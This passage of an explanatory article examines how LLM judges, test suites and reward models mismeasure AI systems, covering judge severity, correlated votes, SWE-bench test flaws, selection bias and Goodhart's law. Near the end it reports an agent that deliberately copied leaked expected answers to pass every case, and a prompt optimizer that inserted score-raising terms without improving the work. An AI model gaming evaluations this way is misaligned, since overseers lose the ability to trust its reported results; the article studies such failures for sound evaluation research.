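The last four rows come from the judges and add up to 9,641. If a school uses one judge, unlimited repeat marks would remove only the 1,877 in the bottom row, less than a fifth of that total.

The audit still reports high dependability for each judge because its formula, like the reliability formula in the previous section, counts only the noise between repetitions as error. Nine judges reached 0.80 with one mark per essay, and the other three reached it with two. Sunkavalli says that this dependability measures consistency, not correctness. If all four judge rows in the table counted as error, the dependability of one mark from a randomly chosen judge would be 14,552/24,193, or 0.60. With unlimited repeats from that judge, it would rise to 0.65.

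Even those lower figures leave out any error that all the judges share. On the English essays, all eleven judges gave lower marks on average than the trained raters in all four sets. The gap was between 1 and 42 per cent of the score range, while the two trained raters in each set differed by 1 per cent or less. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this gap. Paraphrasing the English marking guide considerably changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient, but paraphrasing the Portuguese guide did not.

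The second trained rater also provides a standard for accuracy. Here, the typical error is the root mean squared error, in points on each set's own scale:

| English essay set | Typical error of the best judge | Typical difference between the two trained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Set 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Set 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| Set 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

The best judge beat the second rater on only one set, even though picking the best of eleven after seeing the results favours the judges. The results cover only essay marks from two collections, and other tasks may well produce smaller errors. But a school that checked only whether the marks were repeatable would have approved all twelve judges after one or two repeats.

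Severity matters less when people use the marks only for ranking. In one of the pre-registered tests, the author checked whether severity changes which judges agree best with the human marks. The author estimated each judge's offsets on half of the Brazilian essays, subtracted them from its marks on the other half, and ranked the judges again. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the study's 0.107 threshold for ruling out chance.

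That null result doesn't exclude smaller effects. The twelve judges' agreement scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.38, so a reversal had to span about half of that range to count. The test also concerned rankings of judges, whereas developers usually want to rank the systems being judged. Errors that favour one system, like the judge's leniency towards System B, distort rankings of systems. The audit could not measure these errors because students wrote the essays.

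### Correcting a judge's severity

A small number of human marks can remove much of a constant offset. In an exploratory analysis added after the pre-registration, Sunkavalli selected some essays as anchors, calculated each judge's average difference from the human marks on them, and subtracted it from that judge's marks on other essays. The typical error across the judges was 191 points without correction, 167 with ten anchors, 162 with thirty and 160 with a hundred.

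The improvement levels off quickly for a simple reason. After the correction, a judge's mark for an individual essay still differs from the human mark by about 160 points. An offset estimated from *n* anchors therefore has a standard error of about 160/√*n*, and the combined error is roughly

160 × √(1 + 1/*n*).

For 10, 30 and 100 anchors, this gives 168, 163 and 161, within about a point of the published results. More anchors would give a better estimate of the offset, but the judge's disagreements on particular essays would remain, as would any errors in the human marks. Repetition would have helped much less, since eliminating the average repetition noise entirely would have reduced the original 191 by about five points at most.

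The remaining error matters if students have to reach a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the cheaper judges, wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 per cent. After correction with a hundred anchors, it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent. If the human marks are right, the correction more than halved the number of wrong decisions but still left about a quarter of the essays misclassified.

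Subtracting one number also assumes that the judge is equally harsh on weak and strong essays. The judges were harsher on the stronger essays in two of the four English sets and harsher on the weaker essays in another, while the remaining set showed neither pattern. A correction estimated with one marking scheme also may not suit another. The severity of several judges changed substantially when the judges gave the Brazilian essays a single overall mark instead of five separate ones.

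The correction also has to be redone when the judge changes. The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same providers on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of judge | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes were too large to be due to chance. If a school marked one year's essays with Sonnet 4.5 and the next year's with Sonnet 4.6, it would record a fall of 133 points even if the pupils wrote just as well. The newer model's marks had a slightly higher correlation with the human marks (0.53 against 0.51), so it isn't simply worse. All the judges ran on one company's servers, so differences in how the company ran the models may have contributed to the shifts.

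Rescoring can detect such changes. In simulations with the audit's data, marking the same 20 essays with the old and new versions had at least an 86 per cent chance of detecting each of the four larger shifts. Detecting the smallest shift took about a hundred essays. Rescoring requires no human marks, but it can't show which version is closer to the right mark.

### Several votes from one judge

Researchers also commonly run a judge several times and take the majority verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested how much this improves accuracy. They used LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult for judges, and set the temperature to 0.7 so that the votes could differ.

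Majority voting works well if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong and the votes make independent mistakes. The mistakes here were far from independent. For judges from the Qwen3 family, the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same comparison was between 0.944 and 0.972. If that correlation is ρ, the average of *K* votes is as precise as

*K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five votes from a Qwen3 judge are therefore worth between 1.02 and 1.05 independent ones. The correlations were lower for judges from the MiniMax family, 0.664 to 0.706, but even there five votes are worth only about 1.3 or 1.4.

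In Haldar and Hockenmaier's study, majority votes helped slightly more with the less consistent judges, because a judge that rarely changes its verdict rarely corrects a mistake.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, chose the better answer 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote, 47.5 per cent with three and 48.2 per cent with five, a total gain of about eight comparisons out of 419. Because a single vote was right less than half the time, independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 44 per cent with three votes and 43 per cent with five, by the usual formula for majority voting.

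The effect of correlated errors is clearer with a better judge. The largest Qwen3 model was right 67.8 per cent of the time. If five votes at that accuracy were independent, the majority would be right about 81 per cent of the time. With an error correlation of 0.95, the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use predicts that voting would add less than a tenth of a percentage point. On LLMBar, it predicted the juries' observed accuracy with a median error of 0.8 points, compared with 7.8 points when errors were assumed to be independent.

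Combining many verdicts into a ranking can also make an evaluation look steadier than the judgments behind it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judges to compare answers on five criteria, such as correctness and style, and then overall. The scores on the criteria left unexplained 26 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, and about 90 per cent for a version of DeepSeek-R1 without its usual reasoning. Yet when the verdicts were converted into ratings by the benchmark's standard method, the rankings appeared almost perfectly stable.

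Some of the unexplained part may not be error, since a judge could reasonably consider something outside the five criteria. These judges are also now old. But the stable rankings did not show whether the judges had applied the criteria that the benchmark is meant to measure.

### Test suites

A test suite normally returns the same result each time it runs on the same program in the same environment. Many developers prefer tests to judges for that reason, and because tests run the code. But tests can reject programs that work and accept programs that nobody would want to use.

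SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a change, or patch, to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the patch must pass all of them. Some check that the fault is gone, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having experienced engineers screen 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, three to each problem.

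*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published by OpenAI in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 independent runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4 per cent of the problems had flawed tests that reject working solutions.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited problems. The audit concentrated on problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely. The figure corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Epoch AI, a research institute, had confidently estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems were flawed.

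The 64 runs gave the tests fresh outputs to score and showed that o3 often failed these problems, but not why. The same record of failures can occur because the model cannot fix the fault or because the tests reject its correct fix. OpenAI needed engineers to read the problems and tests to tell which was the case.

Tests can also be too easy to satisfy. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The patches came from AI agents released between mid-2024 and the second half of 2025, so the figure may differ for current agents.

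The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Because maintainers can be inconsistent or too strict, METR needed to know how they would treat patches already known to be acceptable. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the researchers mixed such patches, written by human programmers, into the review. The estimate that maintainers would reject half of the AI-written code that passes the test already allows for noise in their decisions.

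Some of the rejected patches may have fixed the fault, since maintainers also care about whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project. Those patches would count as successes if the target outcome is a working fix, but if the target is a patch that the project would accept, the tests pass far too many. METR also notes that the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, and does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what they can do.

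The two kinds of error push the pass rate in opposite directions. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 per cent of problems. By METR's estimate, maintainers would accept about half of those patches as submitted, or about 30 per cent of the total. The full figure would also include any patches that the tests wrongly rejected and maintainers would have accepted. OpenAI's audit shows that tests do reject working solutions, but it does not show how many of this agent's failed patches work or how many of those a maintainer would merge.

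## Selecting systems with an evaluator and then re-scoring them with it

Developers often score several versions of a system with an evaluator and keep the one with the highest score. They then run the evaluator on it again to check that the result holds. The winner usually scores lower the second time, and its advantage over the other versions is often even smaller when measured by the target outcome.

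Suppose the support company writes 20 new sets of instructions for System A, and its judge scores 200 replies from each version. Nineteen versions work as well as the original, so each solves 60 per cent of problems and has a long-run pass rate of 66 per cent. With 200 replies the standard error is a little over three points, so the highest score among the nineteen will be about 72 per cent by chance. The remaining version makes the replies sound more confident, like System B's. It solves only 55 per cent of problems, but its long-run pass rate is 72 per cent.

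After one round, the lucky version and the confident version score about the same. The company then scores several thousand fresh replies from each. The lucky version drops to 66 per cent and the confident one stays at 72, so the company picks the confident version with more certainty than it had after the first round, even though that version solves fewer problems.

When the system with the highest of several noisy scores is selected, its score has probably benefited from noise. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Re-scoring the system on fresh samples corrects for this because the new noise averages zero. It does not correct for bias in the evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly rewards a confident style, it will do so in every batch.

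### The best of a hundred candidates

A short calculation shows how much of a winner's excess score re-scoring removes. The judge's overall offset can be left out because, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out, adding a constant to every score does not change the ranking. Measured from the average candidate, each score is

score = *q* + *b* + *u*.

Here *q* is the candidate's true quality and *b* is the judge's repeatable error on that candidate. The noise, *u*, covers everything that changes with a fresh sample, including which replies the company happened to score. Suppose the three are independent normal variables with variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the scores have a variance of 1. If one unit of score is five percentage points, the noise is about what would come from scoring 450 replies per candidate.

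The highest of 100 independent draws from this distribution averages 2.51. When the parts of a sum are independent and normal, each part accounts on average for a share of the total equal to its share of the variance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the same rule for a score with a single error term. Half of the winner's 2.51 is therefore quality, 30 per cent is repeatable error and 20 per cent is noise:

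| Winner of 100 candidates | Quality | Repeatable error | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score when selected | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| Score on fresh samples | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2.01 |
| True quality | 1.25 | – | – | 1.25 |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The selection score overstates the winner's quality by about 1.25. Re-scoring removes 0.50, or 40 per cent, of that overstatement. The winner scores 12.5 percentage points above the average candidate when the company selects it and 10 points above on fresh samples, but it is actually about 6 points better.

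The company sees only the two scores. The drop from 2.51 to 2.01 is a fair estimate of how much luck contributed, but the company cannot learn from the scores how the remaining 2.01 divides between quality and repeatable error, for the same reason it could not tell the three worlds apart.

Scoring more replies before the selection helps a little. Scoring unlimited replies from every candidate would remove the noise and raise the winner's average true quality from 1.25 to 1.40. Removing the repeatable error but keeping the original noise would raise it to 1.50, and removing both would raise it to 1.77.

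Testing more candidates raises both the winner's quality and its overstatement. The best of 1,000 has an average quality of 1.62, and the repeatable error that survives re-scoring grows from 0.75 to 0.97. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit on this growth. Apart from any constant offset, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most

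√(2*v* log *K*)

on average, where *K* is the number of candidates and, for normal errors, *v* is the variance of the error. With *v* = 0.5 and *K* = 100 the limit is 2.15, well above the 1.25 calculated here. The proof assumes that very large errors are no more common than they would be in a normal distribution.

### Correlated errors and rare, large ones

The calculation also assumes that the judge's error is unrelated to quality. The company's judge breaks this assumption because its pass rate rises more slowly than the true success rate, so its error falls as quality rises. In the example, a covariance of −0.1 between quality and repeatable error would reduce the winner's selection score to 2.24 and its true quality to 1.12. If the errors vary more than quality does and have a strong enough negative correlation with it, the highest-scoring candidates will be worse than average. A positive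 correlation improves selection but also inflates the winner's score more.

The judge may also make some of the same errors on every candidate. Twenty versions of one assistant probably share much of their tone, and any points the judge adds or subtracts for that shared tone can't affect which version wins. If half the variance in the repeatable error came from something common to all 100 candidates, the winner's true quality would average 1.36.

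Noise can also carry over from selection to re-scoring. If the company generates new replies to the same customers' questions, a version whose strengths happened to suit those questions keeps its advantage, so a proper fresh sample needs new questions. If half of the noise variance came from the match between versions and questions, the winner would score 2.26 when re-scored on the same questions, instead of 2.01.

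Rare, large errors do more damage than any of these. Replace the normal repeatable error with one that is zero for 99 per cent of candidates and +5.5 for the remaining 1 per cent. Its variance is still 0.3, but the winner's true quality behaves very differently as the number of candidates grows:

| Candidates | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Winner's true quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
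| 10 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 300 | 1.44 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.90 |

A set of ten candidates usually contains none with the large error, so selection works well. A set of 100 has about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and that candidate wins almost regardless of its quality. A set of 1,000 contains about ten, and selection at least finds a good one among them. If the errors instead followed a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, larger sets would keep producing larger errors, and the winner's quality would fall towards the average.

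Such a winner would score high again every time it was tested on fresh samples. With 100 candidates, the average overstatement in this example is about 3.7, far above the limit of 2.15 for normal errors with the same variance. A developer who knows only the variance of an evaluator's errors therefore does not know how large the overstatement from selection could be. If the rare large values were in the noise instead, the first fresh sample would expose them.

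### Choosing among four answers

Developers also use judges to select single answers through best-of-*n* selection, in which a system generates *n* answers to a prompt and returns the one the judge scores highest. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from versions of Meta's Llama models. The judge, GPT-5, scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

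The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 within a single prompt. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, because some prompts led to poor answers from every model. A judge can reach a respectable overall correlation by recognizing those prompts, but that does not help it choose among four answers to the same prompt.

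Landesberg measured the value of the choices as the share of the possible gain that the judge captured:

(judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice).

The judge captured 21.0 per cent. If scores and quality were jointly normal with no ties, this share would equal the within-prompt correlation, because the winner's expected quality is the correlation times what perfect selection would achieve. Five other judges, tested on a sample of 500 of the prompts, come close to the rule:

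| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

GPT-5 fell a little short of its 27 per cent, and ties are a likely reason. It gave only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67 per cent of the time, and Landesberg broke ties at random. The judge ran at temperature 0, so scoring the answers again would mostly have produced the same ties.

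In one test, Landesberg asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs, instead of having it score the two separately. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent of pairs, and the share of the possible gain captured rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. The set included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which inflate both figures. The judge could evidently detect differences that its separate scores did not express. But in a stricter best-of-four test that compared every pair within a fixed budget, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring, so a developer can't assume that switching formats will help.

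Correcting the scale of the scores did not help. Landesberg fitted corrections that brought each judge's scores closer to the reference scores without changing their order. The overall correlation improved by about 23 per cent on average, but the gain captured fell by 0.3 percentage points.

The results also depend on which answers are tested. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the gain captured rose to 67.2 per cent, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious answers apart.

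Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are also only a stand-in for quality. Afrin and Shihab ran a smaller test in which correctness was known. A small language model answered school mathematics problems 32 times each, and an evaluator chose one answer per problem. On 120 test problems, the best single evaluator chose a correct answer 7.5 per cent of the time. About 3 per cent of the model's answers were correct, and perfect selection would have found a correct answer for 37 per cent of the problems. The evaluator therefore achieved about an eighth of the possible gain, though the estimate is imprecise because there were so few problems.

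### Goodhart's law and reward models

People who set targets met this problem long before there were language models. The economist Charles Goodhart described it in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy, and the usual wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues trace that wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. They also use a division of the law into four types, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2018:

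- Regressional: selection favours candidates with lucky or irrelevant errors, as in the normal example above.
- Extremal: selection reaches unusual candidates, for which the measure no longer tracks the goal.
- Causal: selection favours a feature that accompanies quality without producing it, such as length.
- Adversarial: the system being measured actively manipulates the measure.

Measuring any of these in language models requires a great many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and tracked their gold scores.

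The proxy's own score kept rising as selection became stronger, while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. For best-of-*n* selection, the gain in the gold score followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original. The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. Proxies that were larger or had more training data gave higher gold scores.

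Best-of-*n* selection moves along this curve slowly as *n* grows. If the gain from selecting with a proxy peaked at *n* = 1,000, where *d* is 2.43, selecting from 60,000 answers would still keep about 91 per cent of the peak gain. Losing all of it would take about 50 billion answers. Training a model against the proxy can move it much further from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a different formula, *d*(α − β log *d*).

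The gold score would not have fallen if these proxies had only independent, normal errors, because the winner's quality would then have risen with every extra candidate, as in the example of the best of a hundred. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal type, in which stronger selection finds answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the same explanation for reward models in general.

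The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, and its gold standard was itself a reward model, so it did not measure how far the gold scores were from what people wanted. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to show the adversarial type, and warned that the formulas might fail once models could manipulate a measure.

### What later experiments changed

Besides rising and then falling, true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to a 2025 theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi summarizes. The outcome depends on where the proxy's errors lie among the answers that selection favours. Later work proved that the quantity under the root in Gao and colleagues' formula is in general an upper bound on the divergence, so *d* can overstate how far best-of-*n* selection has moved.

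Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues found that the highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons.

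This growth is very slow. If the gain were proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted the data almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain, but growth proportional to *M* or √*M* fitted much worse.

Their theory also explains why more scoring doesn't make up for missing labels. It treats the answers as independent draws from a normal distribution and the comparisons as information about which ones are better. In that model, the true gain cannot exceed

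σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The number of answers that the proxy scores does not appear in this limit. A developer can generate and score as many candidates as the budget allows, but the gain they can support depends on how many comparisons carry information about true quality. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with models trained against the proxy.

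An evaluator that agrees well with the gold standard before optimization may still give poor results when a system is optimized against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models that write their verdicts as text, as judges do. Those that reasoned before answering did better on a fixed test than those that gave only an answer. When each kind was used to train a writing model, the advantage usually reversed, and partly trained reward models sometimes provided better training signals than fully trained ones. These results also rest on a gold model and compare particular training methods in one domain, so they do not show that reasoning makes a reward model worse. But a developer who has checked an evaluator's accuracy should check it again after optimizing against it.

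### Optimizing prompts against a judge

The experiments with gold models control the optimization carefully but replace people with a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on working systems, most of which reviewed contracts and other legal documents. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt, and the software kept the versions that scored higher.

An agent passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis suite, but it had used answers left over from earlier evaluations that were accessible in its working environment. When Wahi ran the agent in a clean environment, it passed 32 of the 47 cases (68.1 per cent). The same thing happened in six suites, where the contaminated runs all scored 100 per cent and the clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent. The agent's recorded reasoning showed that it was copying the expected answer on purpose, which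 resembles the adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues did not expect from the models of 2022.

Rerunning the contaminated evaluation would have produced 100 per cent again. The problem was discovered because the agent passed a faulty case whose expected answer no honest analysis would give. New cases would also have exposed the problem if the agent could not access their answers. The 68.1 per cent, which Wahi calls the agent's true capability, is also an automatic score. It removes the effect of the leaked answers but still includes any errors in the judge's verdicts.

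New cases would not have exposed another of the failures. A judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers, and the optimizing model identified terms that raised the score and rewrote the prompt so that every explanation included them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at identifying defects. Explanations of new contracts would have contained the same terms, which would have raised the score again. No suite is the right size to produce both percentages, so the two rates probably come from different sets of cases, and the size of the rise is only approximate.

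Wahi also gives an example that looks like the winner's curse. After tuning on 15 software repositories, a judge matched the reference score exactly on 80 per cent of them, but on only 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54. Some of the drop may come from the reference scores, since people scored only 15 of the repositories and a model scored the rest.

These are one engineer's reports on private systems that nobody else can rerun. Most of the suites had fewer than 20 cases, each pass rate came from a single run, and all the models belonged to one family. The reports show that such failures occur in practice, but they can't show how often.

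Wahi's best evidence of real improvement came from a suite of 100 contracts. The software optimized the prompt on 81 of them and held out the other 19. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 and 10.5 points on the 19, and Wahi takes the similar gains as evidence that the improvement was general. But the gain on the 19 contracts is only two extra passes. The same judge also scored both groups, so both gains could have come from a prompt that was better suited to the judge but no better at editing contracts. Distinguishing this from real improvement would require checking the new prompt's edits against known correct edits.

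## What other evaluators and built-in tests can show without target outcomes

Collecting known correct answers takes time and money, so a developer will want a cheaper way to find an evaluator's errors. One judge's verdicts aren't enough, as the three worlds with the same pass rate showed. But since the 1970s statisticians have had methods for estimating the error rates of several raters at once without any true answers. If those methods worked for language-model judges, the support company could run a few different judges and skip the follow-up calls.

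### Error rates from agreement alone

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients when nobody knows the right answer. Applied to support replies and a panel of judges, it works like this:

1. Give each reply a provisional probability of having solved the problem, such as the share of judges that passed it.
2. Treat those probabilities as the truth, and calculate the overall success rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity.
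3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for each reply, so that the more accurate judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this a latent-class model, because each reply belongs to a class (solved or not solved) that nobody observes.

S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two tests can be enough, provided they are used on two groups with different true rates and each test has the same error rates in both groups. Suppose the company adds a second judge, Judge 2, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. It runs both judges on System A and on an older system that solves only 20 per cent of problems. The company knows none of these figures, but it observes the following:

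| | System A | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 passes | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Judge 2 passes | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Both pass | 0.456 | 0.192 |

That is six observed numbers for six unknowns: two success rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. Write *p* and *q* for the success rates of System A and the older system, and *D*₁ and *D*₂ for how much more often each judge passes a good reply than a bad one. Each judge's pass rate differs between the systems by (*p* − *q*)*D*. Both differences are 0.24, so

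(*p* − *q*)²*D*₁*D*₂ = 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.0576.

If the judges make their mistakes independently, the share of replies that both pass exceeds the product of their pass rates by *p*(1 − *p*)*D*₁*D*₂ for System A, and by *q*(1 − *q*)*D*₁*D*₂ for the older system. From the table, these excesses are 0.0864 and 0.0576. Dividing by the first equation gives

*p*(1 − *p*) = 1.5(*p* − *q*)² and *q*(1 − *q*) = (*p* − *q*)².

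One solution is *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2. The only other solution is its mirror image, *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.8, in which both judges pass bad replies more often than good ones. If the company is willing to rule that out, it has found System A's true success rate without following up with any customers.

The calculation depends on conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a reply solved the customer's problem, one judge's verdict does not help predict the other's. Among replies that left a customer stuck, for example, Judge 2 must be no more likely to wrongly approve those that Judge 1 approved than those it rejected.

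### Repeat scores break the assumption

Suppose the company saves money by running Judge 1 twice instead of adding Judge 2. If Judge 1 always returns the same verdict on the same text, the two runs agree on every reply. The same equations then give success rates of 0.66 and 0.42, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1. Those values would mean that Judge 1 is perfectly accurate, but the agreement between runs shows only that it is consistent.

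Some randomness in the verdicts does not let repeated runs show whether the judge measures the intended outcome. If the judge has a usual verdict on each reply and returns it 95 per cent of the time, a latent-class model fitted to three or more runs would put System A's success rate at about 68 per cent and the judge's sensitivity and specificity at 95 per cent. The model would fit the data perfectly, because its two classes would be the replies the judge usually passes and the replies it usually fails.

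The error occurs at step 3. A pass from a judge with Judge 1's error rates triples the odds that the problem was solved, since 0.90/0.30 = 3. For System A the odds start at 1.5 to 1, so passes from five such independent judges would raise them to about 365 to 1, a probability of more than 99 per cent. With one consistent judge, the first pass raises the probability to 82 per cent and the next four leave it unchanged.

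Two different judges can also violate the independence assumption. Suppose a confident tone tends to fool both, so that they both pass 12 per cent of the unsuccessful replies instead of the 6 per cent that independence implies. Each judge's error rates and pass rates stay the same, but the shares of the two systems' replies that both judges pass rise to 0.48 and 0.24. The equations now put System A's success rate at 65.7 per cent, which is almost as far from the truth as Judge 1's pass rate of 66 per cent. They also overstate each judge's specificity by ten percentage points. The equations still fit exactly, so the company has no sign that the estimates are wrong. These errors arise even though the correlation between the two judges' mistakes, over all of System A's replies, is only about 0.16.

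A larger panel produces more combinations of verdicts than the model has unknowns, which can expose some kinds of dependence but not an error that the whole panel shares. If every judge responded to whether a reply sounds like a solution, each with independent noise, the model would correctly estimate the share of replies that sound like solutions.

### How independent different judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the dependence among nine judges from seven model families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs in the main test had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

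The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula that gave the worth of several votes from one judge, the panel's effective number of independent judges is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they erred independently. They agreed unanimously on 319 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. The two most strongly correlated judges were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

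Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings, since people often disagreed about the same sentences. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of people chose the same label. Independently built judges could also fail together because some items are hard for any reader. That would be a less worrying sign about the models, but it would still violate the assumption.

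Kohli also ran the Dawid–Skene method on the panel's verdicts. It labelled 70.7 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 72.0 per cent for a plain majority vote. On a second dataset it did slightly better than the majority (89.5 against 88.7 per cent), and on two others it did about the same. These results test the method's labels rather than its estimates of each judge's error rates, but the method calculates the labels from those estimates.

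*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) describes a less correlated panel, in which five small open models, each with two different prompts, chose the better of two answers. The average error correlation was about 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. They were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

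Treating correlated votes as separate evidence can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs, each with ten votes, and tested whether the judges significantly preferred one side. In the worst-affected category, counting all 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant result in 79 per cent of the sets, while counting each pair once gave one in 52 per cent. In two other categories, the two tests almost always agreed.

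The effective number describes how precisely a panel estimates its average error rate, but does not predict whether the majority will be right. A mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges had an effective number of 3.83, but its majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the majority of the three strong judges.

Both studies needed correct answers to calculate these correlations. The support company can see how often its judges agree, but it cannot tell how often they are wrong when they agree.

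Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Judges 1 and 2 pass 66 and 56 per cent of System A's replies, so at least one of them is five or more points from the true rate. If their mistakes are independent, they give different verdicts on 31 per cent of the replies. One judge is wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 31 per cent, and the worse judge mislabels at least 15 per cent. The company can work this out without any outcomes. If the judges had agreed on every reply, the company would not have learned how often they were wrong.

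### Ranking systems without outcomes

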